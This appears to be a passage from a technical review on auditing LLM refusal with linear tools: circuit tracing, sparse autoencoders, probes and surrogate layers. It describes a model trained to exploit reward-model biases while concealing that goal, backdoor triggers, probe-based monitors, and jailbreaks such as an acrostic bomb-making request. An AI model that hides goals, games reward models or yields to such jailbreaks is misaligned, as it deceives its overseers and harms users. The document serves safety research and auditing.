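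The tiny error confirms that Golden froze the right quantities. It doesn't show that the model is close to linear, because any single nonzero input x can be mapped exactly to any output y by the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖². Golden's matrices contain more information than that one, since they come from the model's own weights. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their strongest directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". But Golden notes that the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the original input, so each prompt needs its own calculation.

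### A gated example

MLPs in Llama models multiply two linear functions of the input together, after passing one of them through Swish. Consider a single unit of this kind that produces a refusal signal. Its inputs are d, signs of danger in a request, and p, signs of an innocent purpose:

y = Swish(d − p) × (d + p).

Freezing the Swish factor for two similar requests gives two maps:

d = 5, p = 3 (refused): y = 1.76d + 1.76p = 14.1

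d = 4, p = 4 (answered): y = 0d + 0p = 0

Each map is exact for its own request. The nonlinearity is now in the choice of map, which depends on comparing d with p, and neither map includes that comparison. The table shows the results of applying the first map to other requests. For comparison, the last column uses the tangent, the affine function that matches the unit's output and slopes at the first request.

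| Request | Actual output | Map frozen at d = 5, p = 3 | Tangent at d = 5, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 5, p = 3 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| d = 5, p = 4 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| d = 4, p = 4 | 0 | 14.1 | −3.4 |

More evidence of an innocent purpose halves the real signal, but the frozen map predicts a slight increase. The tangent is much more accurate because it includes the effect of p on the gate.

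Without the tangent's constant, the slopes alone would give 31.5 for the first request instead of 14.1. Golden reports a similar failure in real models, where the ordinary slopes don't reproduce the output. The frozen map is therefore suited to dividing up an output the model has already produced, while the slopes are suited to predicting the effect of a small change. Someone who wants to know why a model answered a slightly different request needs the slopes.

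In a pilot experiment, Golden took the matrices from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and blended their output into a later layer while Qwen 3 8B processed unrelated text. Given "Here is a painting of the", the model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices had carried over the answer to their own prompt, which is useful for steering but doesn't predict what the model would otherwise have written. Researchers would learn more about refusal by comparing the matrices from a refused request with those from a nearly identical answered one than by studying either set alone.

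### Sparse features and error terms

The circuit-tracing method of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also makes a model linear for one prompt, but it tries to keep the intermediate steps readable. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, replace a model's MLPs with a large set of features. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer. If the sum is below a threshold, the feature outputs zero. Otherwise it passes the sum on and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

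fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),  ŷₗ = D₁→ₗf₁ + … + Dₗ→ₗfₗ.

JumpReLU is the threshold function, E and D are trained matrices, and ŷₗ approximates the output of the MLP in layer l. Training minimizes the squared error of ŷ plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero on each token.

These features are not linear maps, because they have a threshold. Sparse autoencoders are not linear either, since they also set most of their features to zero. A single thresholded feature can compute the rare conjunction 5ab that the linear surrogate largely missed in the first worked example. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature outputs a + b when both are true and zero otherwise, so multiplying its output by 2.5 gives exactly 5ab. A linear surrogate might therefore lose refusal even where a sparse replacement preserves it.

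To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run. They also add an error term at every token and layer, equal to the real MLP output minus the features' approximation. The resulting model matches the original exactly, again by construction. Each feature's input is now a sum of linear contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and the researchers draw these contributions as a graph. The graph has no edges into the error terms, so any influence that begins there is unexplained.

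An error term is what a particular set of sparse features misses. It can include computations that a linear map would copy easily, so it is not the same as the nonlinear residual.

### How closely the replacement matches

Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and including easier tokens would probably have raised the figure.

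Matching the model's top token is also a lenient standard. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of the output distribution. A replacement could therefore match the top token while missing much of the model's other computation.

Ameisen and colleagues don't give an agreement rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model in their safety case studies. Its replacement has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's replacement, even though it has three times as many features. In one published graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39% began in error terms.

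Adding the error terms makes the replacement model's outputs match the original's, but the two models may still work differently. When the researchers made the same change to activations in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible, because it can't adjust when an activation changes. The frozen map in the gated example had the same weakness.

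### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the paper's case studies all come from those prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues describe refusal as a two-stage process. Features for specific dangers, which also respond to ordinary text, activate more general "harmful request" features, which respond mainly in chats and lead to a refusal. Replacement models trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This suggests that the model learned about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that later training connected them to refusal, which fits Weng and colleagues' finding that base models already distinguish harmful requests. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently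 influenced refusals. These features formed loose groups, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

One of their case studies resembles the conjunction in the toy example. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. Just after it wrote the word, features for bombs were active, but features for making a bomb were not. Activating a bomb-making feature at that point triggered the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

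Refusal in this case seems to have required combining the subject with the request, not just evidence of each. A linear surrogate fitted on ordinary text would probably lose that kind of computation. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the value it naturally took later. The intervention also worked only when the attention patterns could change, so its effect didn't come from the MLPs alone.

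Freezing attention also gave a misleading result on this prompt. Haiku's refusal started at the beginning of a sentence, so Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features that mark new sentences. The model mostly refused more directly when attention was frozen, but continued to comply when attention could change. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that steering refusal depends little on changes in attention patterns, because here the model had to assemble the refusal signal itself from different parts of the conversation.

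Ameisen and colleagues also gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and refusal features were active just before its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the request's tokens were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. They note that the text was unlike the replacement model's training data. Many jailbreaks are also unlike that data, so the method may work worst on the requests that matter most to an auditor.

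One could check this with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that calculates how much each error term affects each feature and the output. If error terms supplied a much larger share of the refusal signal on disguised requests than on plain ones, successful explanations of plain refusals would be of little use for understanding jailbreaks.

### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One feature that represented the biases was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of 100 cases when the same text appeared without chat formatting.

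Suppressing this and related features weakened the behavior. The probability of the model adding a verse about the poem it had just written fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of samples in which the model urged users to call emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it urged them to vote fell from 56% to 0%. The model's tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes depended mostly on other features.

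The replacement had been trained only on pretraining-style text, including invented documents about the biases, so the researchers could find the goal without examples of the model acting on it. But they already knew what to look for, and the documents explicitly described the goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could easily miss important safety-relevant computation in a real audit.

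The always-active feature also shows how the choice of calibration data could affect a linear surrogate. Suppose the model adds its extra verse when it is in a chat (a = 1) and has just written a poem (b = 1), so the behavior depends on the product ab. Chats are rare in web text, so ab is rarely 1 there, and a surrogate fitted on that text would largely miss it. On chats, a is always 1, so ab equals b, and a linear map could copy it exactly if b were linearly readable. A surrogate fitted on chats might therefore preserve hidden behavior that one fitted on web text would remove.

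### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Before circuit tracing, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, had studied a similar error in SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activation x at a single point in the model instead of imitating a layer. The researchers fitted the best affine prediction of the reconstruction error from x, which splits the activation into three parts (leaving out the constant):

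x = S(x) + Bx + n(x).

S(x) is the SAE's reconstruction, Bx is the linearly predictable part of the error, and n(x) is the remaining "nonlinear error". In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the linear part accounted for 15 to 72% of the error's variance. Wider SAEs made smaller errors, but in the middle layers the improvement came almost entirely from the linear part. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given sparsity.

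When Engels and colleagues put either part back into the running model, text prediction recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. But the nonlinear part was harder to interpret. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and produced features that were somewhat harder to describe.

The term "nonlinear error" is easy to misread as evidence of nonlinear computation in the model. Rearranging the equation gives

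S(x) + n(x) = (I − B)x,

so the reconstruction and its nonlinear error add up to a linear function of the activation. The nonlinearity in n(x) is the SAE's own, with the sign reversed. It says nothing about whether the model's layers are nonlinear, and an SAE with a large nonlinear error could sit after a perfectly linear layer.

### Is information about harm in the error?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE reconstructions preserve information about harmful intent. They trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests, ordinary requests, several jailbreaks, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as counting the words in a harmful passage. They tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions.

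On the new data, an ordinary linear probe scored at least 0.999, meaning that it ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in at most one pair in a thousand. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower, making the same error in about one pair in twenty. With an SAE fine-tuned on chats, the gap was 0.039. On held-out data resembling the training data, the gap was only about 0.002 for both SAEs.

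Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information, which would mean some of it is in the error. Alternatively, the second probe could have learned a direction that worked only for familiar jailbreaks while a better one was still available, as happened with Yoo and Skapars's deception probe. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new data would distinguish between these explanations.

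Even if the error contains the missing information, the model may still encode harm linearly. The ordinary probe is linear and detects harmful intent almost perfectly. By the equation above, restoring n(x) alone would turn the reconstruction into (I − B)x. If I − B is invertible, a linear probe could recover from (I − B)x everything it could recover from x.

Probes on small sets of SAE features also generalized worse than the ordinary probe. A probe on one feature couldn't fit even the training data, and one on about 20 features could but did distinctly worse on the new data. Discussing these results, Sam Marks objected that such probes don't test whether an SAE decomposes activations completely, because even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalize. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the test on full reconstructions, since a perfect reconstruction would equal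 x.

Work on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. A follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better but do not improve sparse probes in difficult conditions. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee better probes, a weakness much like that of R².

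SAEs were more useful to the DeepMind team for checking its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training its final probes, so an SAE helped to clean the data on which the ordinary probe achieved its near-perfect score.

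## What the cases show and how an audit should use linear tools

The seven groups of experiments changed different parts of a model and measured different things. Several tested a safety behavior, but none counted refusals after replacing a layer with a fitted linear map.

| Case | Replaced or fitted | Still nonlinear | Measured | Safety behavior tested? | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MLP | One MLP, by a linear map | Attention, normalization, all other MLPs | Perplexity, R² | No | Often cheap on average, with the damage falling on few tokens |
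| Blocks and attention | One or more blocks or attention layers, mostly by linear maps | The remaining layers | Perplexity, benchmark accuracy | Only after removing blocks without a surrogate | Errors build up, and perplexity is a poor guide to specific abilities |
| Source of refusal | MLP weights moved between models; blocks skipped using small adapters | Everything, including the adapters | Refusals, unsafe answers | Yes, but without linear surrogates | MLPs carry much of refusal, and jailbreak resistance is fragile |
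| Steering | Attention patterns held fixed | MLPs, normalization | Refusals under steering | Yes, for the steering response | About nine-tenths of the effect survives fixed patterns |
| Stitching | An affine map between two models | Both models in full | Transfer of probes and vectors | Yes, in small tests of refusal | Probes usually transfer better than steering vectors |
| Deception probes | A linear classifier on activations | The whole model | Detection of lies | Yes, detection only | Lies are often linearly readable if the training data is varied |
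| One-prompt models | Input-dependent parts frozen, or MLPs replaced by sparse features | Nothing, or the features' thresholds | Match to the original, effects of interventions | Yes, in case studies | They can explain one refusal but may not predict the next |

### Reading, moving and replacing

The evidence is strongest for using linear probes to read concepts. They detected harmful requests almost perfectly in several studies and often worked even on models trained to hide a goal. Most of their failures probably had causes other than nonlinear encoding.

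The evidence partly supports transferring concepts between models. After transfer, probes kept most of their ability to detect a concept, but steering vectors sometimes lost more than half their effect.

Almost no studies have tested whether safety behavior survives when linear surrogates replace a model's computation. The closest result comes from Li and Harris, who skipped blocks and used adapters that preserved mathematics far better than safety. Those adapters were not linear, so the result suggests a risk for linear surrogates but doesn't measure it. Probes are also much easier to test than layer swaps, so this ranking partly reflects which methods researchers have studied.

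In the 36 models Weng and colleagues examined, adding an MLP's output to the residual stream left harmful and harmless requests about as linearly separable as before, or slightly less so. Together, the cases therefore suggest that a swap could stop a model from refusing while leaving both a harm probe's results and perplexity almost unchanged.

### What might be in the nonlinear residual

A safety computation depends on a layer's nonlinear residual only if it combines information in a way that no affine map can, and no earlier layer has already combined that information. If an earlier layer has, a linear surrogate only needs to pass the result along. Three computations are good candidates, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

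A request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous because of both its topic and what it asks for. The evidence that refusal depends on this combination is weak but suggestive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for making a bomb could trigger refusal where general bomb features barely did, but this was tested on only one prompt, with the feature strongly amplified. Jayabahu's queue experiment shows more clearly that middle layers can combine two facts nonlinearly, but it involved a logical rule rather than refusal.

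A more direct test would use four versions of a request, crossing a dangerous or harmless topic with a request for instructions or for history. Let ρ₁₁ be the layer's nonlinear residual when the topic is dangerous and the request is for instructions, ρ₁₀ when only the topic is dangerous, ρ₀₁ when the request is for instructions on a harmless topic, and ρ₀₀ when neither is true. Then

I = ρ₁₁ − ρ₁₀ − ρ₀₁ + ρ₀₀

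is the part of the layer's response to the combination that the surrogate can't supply. If I has a large component along the refusal direction, averaged over many such sets, the layer computes part of the conjunction in its nonlinear residual.

There is moderate evidence that late MLPs turn the recognition of harm into refusal, and weaker evidence that they need their nonlinear part to do it. The best clue is that in the reasoning models Weng and colleagues tested, harm stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' refusal signal jumped just before the answer.

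A linear map could produce the jump if the model represented harm more strongly, or in a different direction, just before the answer. Harm probes did become less accurate in the middle of the reasoning, so the difference between harmful and harmless inputs is not constant. If that difference were the same at both positions, a single affine map would write the same amount at both, and the jump would look like a product of "harmful" and "about to answer".

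In three models, requests disguised by the jailbreak methods PAIR and AutoDAN kept more of the harm signal than those disguised by a third, ReNeLLM, yet the MLPs still added little refusal signal. This could mean that the harm signal has to pass a threshold before the MLPs respond, which would be nonlinear. It could also mean that the disguise adds a second signal that cancels the harm signal, which a linear map could copy. The results are averages over groups of prompts, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

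**Rare triggers.** A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or date appears in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a 2024 experiment in which linear probes detected triggered behavior in such models with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built the probes from pairs of short exchanges, such as "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

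The consequence of a trigger can thus be linearly readable, but this doesn't show how the model detects the trigger. The evidence that detection is nonlinear is weak. A better reason to expect a surrogate to lose this detection is that, if the trigger never appears in the calibration data, fitting doesn't penalize the surrogate for ignoring it.

A surrogate that has lost the original model's backdoor looks safer than the original in a safety test, whereas one that has lost refusal looks less safe. Failing to find a mechanism in a simplified copy doesn't show that the original lacks it, a general issue that Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem.

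### Fitting the surrogate for an audit

No accepted standard covers this kind of audit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has no standardized system for auditing its experiments. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism; a third later found that both were partly right. But published work contains most of the pieces that an audit of linear surrogates would need.

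An auditor should start with four kinds of text: ordinary text, harmful requests, requests that look harmful but aren't, and conversations in which the model deceives. Each set needs separate prompts for fitting and testing. Fitting one surrogate on each set and testing it on all four gives 16 values of R², which would show whether a surrogate that fits ordinary text well fails on the other sets. A fifth surrogate, fitted on a mixture of the sets, would show whether one surrogate can work for all four.

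This follows the practice that Barez and colleagues recommend for reconstructed activations, which is to calculate the unexplained variance on prompts that produce the behavior of interest. Because a few high-variance outputs can still dominate that score, the auditor should also report R² along the refusal direction r:

R²ᵣ = 1 − Σ(r·(y − ŷ))² / Σ(r·(y − ȳ))².

The calibration text must include the chat template and enough examples of the position just before the answer. With a 4,096-dimensional input, a surrogate has 4,097 coefficients for each output coordinate, but 200 requests supply only 200 examples of that position. Without a ridge penalty, the surrogate could fit those examples perfectly and still fail on new requests.

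An untrained model is a useful baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders are often similar whether the model is trained or has random weights. The same could be true of R². Fitting a surrogate to a randomly initialized copy of the layer would show how much of the R² comes from the architecture alone.

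### Measuring behavior before and after

The auditor then runs the original model, the model with the surrogate and the mean-ablated model on the same prompts, and measures refusal, over-refusal, probe AUROC and the steering response in each. The auditor should test probes in two ways, first with the original probe and then with one retrained on the altered model. The auditor should also test steering at several strengths, and measure the harmless average again after the swap.

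An audit should test over-refusal separately on difficult prompts, because easier ones can hide it. When Eswar and colleagues silenced rows of weights to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse more requests about hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. But on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

A swap can also leave the model writing text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) separates the share of answers that are unsafe from the share of all prompts that lead to unsafe output, and reports how many responses count as answers. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 200 harmful requests and 20 of those answers are unsafe. If a swap raises these numbers to 56 and 24, the share of answers that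 are unsafe falls from 50% to 43%, but the share of prompts that lead to unsafe output rises from 10% to 12%.

### Is the damage specific?

Mean ablation shows how much the layer contributes to a behavior, but not whether the surrogate's error is especially harmful. The model might lose refusals after any disturbance of that size. To check, the auditor can keep the original layer and add a random error as long as the nonlinear residual:

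y′ = y + ‖ρ(x)‖ · u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. If refusal falls from 80% to 60% with the surrogate but only to 78% with the random error, the surrogate has lost something that refusal needs. If it falls to 60% with both, the model may simply be sensitive to errors.

The choice of random direction can change the conclusion. In earlier experiments, errors from sparse autoencoders changed a model's predictions far more than random errors of the same length, which made the autoencoders look unusually destructive. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that much of the difference arose because the random errors were too mild a baseline. They were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

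Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference between them as the direction. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, perturbations in this direction did about as much damage as the autoencoders' errors, although the match varied by layer. An audit should use this kind of baseline. A stricter baseline would add the surrogate's own error from a different prompt, which has a realistic direction but no connection to the current request.

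It also helps to check whether the choice of layer or component matters, as Eswar and colleagues did by silencing random rows. An audit of surrogates could run a similar check by replacing other layers whose surrogates make errors of similar size.

### Putting the residual back

If refusal falls by more than it does under the random error, the auditor can look for the tokens where the loss occurs. The method is to restore the true residual at some tokens and use the surrogate everywhere else:

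yₜ = Wxₜ + b + mₜρ(xₜ),

with mₜ = 1 at the chosen tokens and 0 at the others. Good places to start are the words that name the topic, the last token of the request, the template tokens before the answer and the first words of the reply. Balogh's gate was poor at finding the tokens that need the full MLP, so it would be a bad way to choose them. The share of the lost behavior that returns is

recovery = (restored − surrogate) / (full − surrogate).

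If the surrogate lowers refusal from 80% to 60%, and restoring the residual at the token just before the answer raises it to 76%, the recovery is 80%, because 16 of the 20 lost points return. The auditor should compare this with restoring the residual at the same number of random tokens. A large recovery at one position and little elsewhere would be good evidence that the computation happens there. Recovery can exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A small recovery doesn't show that a token is irrelevant, since the behavior may need the residual at several tokens together.

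When only one layer is replaced, restoring the residual at a token means running the real layer there. When several are replaced, the real layer's input already contains errors from the earlier surrogates. The auditor can run the real layer on that altered input, which shows what it can still do despite the errors, or paste in the output saved from the intact model, which also corrects them. The auditor should report which method they used.

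### How many prompts are enough?

Many refusal tests use too few prompts to detect a moderate change. If a model refuses 80% of 200 requests, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 80% ± 5.5 points.

The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and rates close to 0 or 100%, runs from 73.9% to 85.0%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 prompts.

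Suppose the refusal rate drops to 72% after the swap. If the auditor used different prompts before and after, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±8.3 points, so the drop could be noise. Using the same prompts allows a paired comparison, which depends on how many prompts changed from refusal to no refusal and how many changed the other way. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes McNemar's test for this kind of data.

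| Same 8-point drop on 200 prompts | Refused only before | Refused only after | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one-way changes | 20 | 4 | 3.3 to 12.7 points |
| Changes in both directions | 46 | 30 | −0.5 to 16.5 points |

If the swap had no effect, a split as uneven as the one in the first row would occur in only about two of every thousand tests. In the second row, the changes mostly cancel, so the same drop is weak evidence of an effect. If the model samples its replies at random, the auditor should generate several replies per prompt and average the results for each prompt first, because ten replies to one request aren't ten independent tests.

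Behavioral loss is even less certain than the rates it comes from. Suppose the mean-ablated model refuses 60% of requests, making the loss (80 − 72)/(80 − 60), or 40%. If the three rates came from separate samples of 200 prompts, the 95% interval would run from roughly 2% to 78%. Testing all three models on the same prompts would usually narrow this interval. The auditor can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the prompts and recalculating the ratio.

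A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the swap was harmless. The auditor should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules it out. If six prompts changed from refusal to no refusal and four others changed the opposite way, the estimated drop in the refusal rate is 1 percentage point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1. This rules out a 5-point loss but not a 3-point loss.

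### What an auditor may conclude

Barez and colleagues accept using probes to establish that information is present and to look for hidden sensitive information. They reject concluding from a low score that a property is absent, or from a high score that the model uses it. Conclusions drawn from the other linear tools need similar limits.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
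| A probe detects the concept | The information is linearly readable there | The model uses it |
| A probe doesn't detect it | This probe failed on this data | The concept is absent or nonlinear |
| Steering changes the behavior | Later layers respond to this vector | The model normally produces the same signal |
| Steering has no effect | This vector failed at these strengths and positions | No direction controls the behavior |
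| The behavior survives a swap | On these prompts, the altered model doesn't need the layer's nonlinear residual | The layer is linear, or the behavior would survive on other prompts |
| The behavior disappears, but survives random error | It depends on something this surrogate lost | No linear map could preserve it |

A high probe score could come from the probe learning arbitrary patterns, so the auditor should train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and compare the scores. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects, the auditor can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the behavior changes. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have another way to produce it.

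If the behavior disappears after a swap, the next step is to refit the surrogate on balanced calibration data, as in the test suggested for late MLPs. If the behavior is still missing after refitting on several such datasets, that would be much stronger evidence that it depends on a nonlinear computation.

Finding a problem usually justifies a firmer conclusion than finding none. One confirmed backdoor shows that a model is unsafe. If none of 200 prompts produces harmful behavior, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 1.5%, and the test provides no information about a secret trigger that wasn't in any of the prompts. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly what an analysis covered. For example, another auditor can check the claim that "replacing the layer 20 MLP lowered refusal by 1 point on 200 plain requests, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 4.1,"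 but can't check the claim that "refusal is linear."

### Useful without being faithful

A linear tool can be useful without copying a model's computation. For example, an auditor can use a probe that reliably flags lies without knowing how the model produces them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a case where probes had a high AUROC but steering couldn't correct the model's errors. It suggests using the probe as an independent monitor that sends likely errors to a person for review.

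Simplicity can be an advantage. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, argues that a linear probe can't collude with the model it monitors, though another language model might. In *AlphaSteer*, the linear refusal map left average performance on four tests of usefulness almost unchanged (67.3, compared with 67.1 for the original model), while the nonlinear alternative lowered it to 56.1.

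Weng and colleagues built a tool from their two measurements, one for recognizing harm and one for writing refusal. Before the model answers, a classifier uses these measurements to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. Across eight models, this cut the success rate of previously successful jailbreaks from 96% to 35%, and the refusal rate for previously refused harmless requests from 89% to 56%. Using both measurements worked better than using either alone. The tool detects harm with linear probes but doesn't reproduce the path from recognition to refusal.

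This argument means the auditor has to show instead that a monitor works on new data, at a fixed false-alarm rate, and better than methods that need fewer resources. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools by how much better another AI system predicts a model's behavior with the tool than without it. Similar tests often use models that researchers have trained to hide something, and it is unclear whether success on those models carries over to behavior that arises naturally.

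A linear tool that is useful for one job is also not necessarily useful for another. A probe can be excellent at detecting harm in the original model without showing whether a linear surrogate would preserve refusal. Anyone who deploys a model with replaced layers still has to test that model's refusals.
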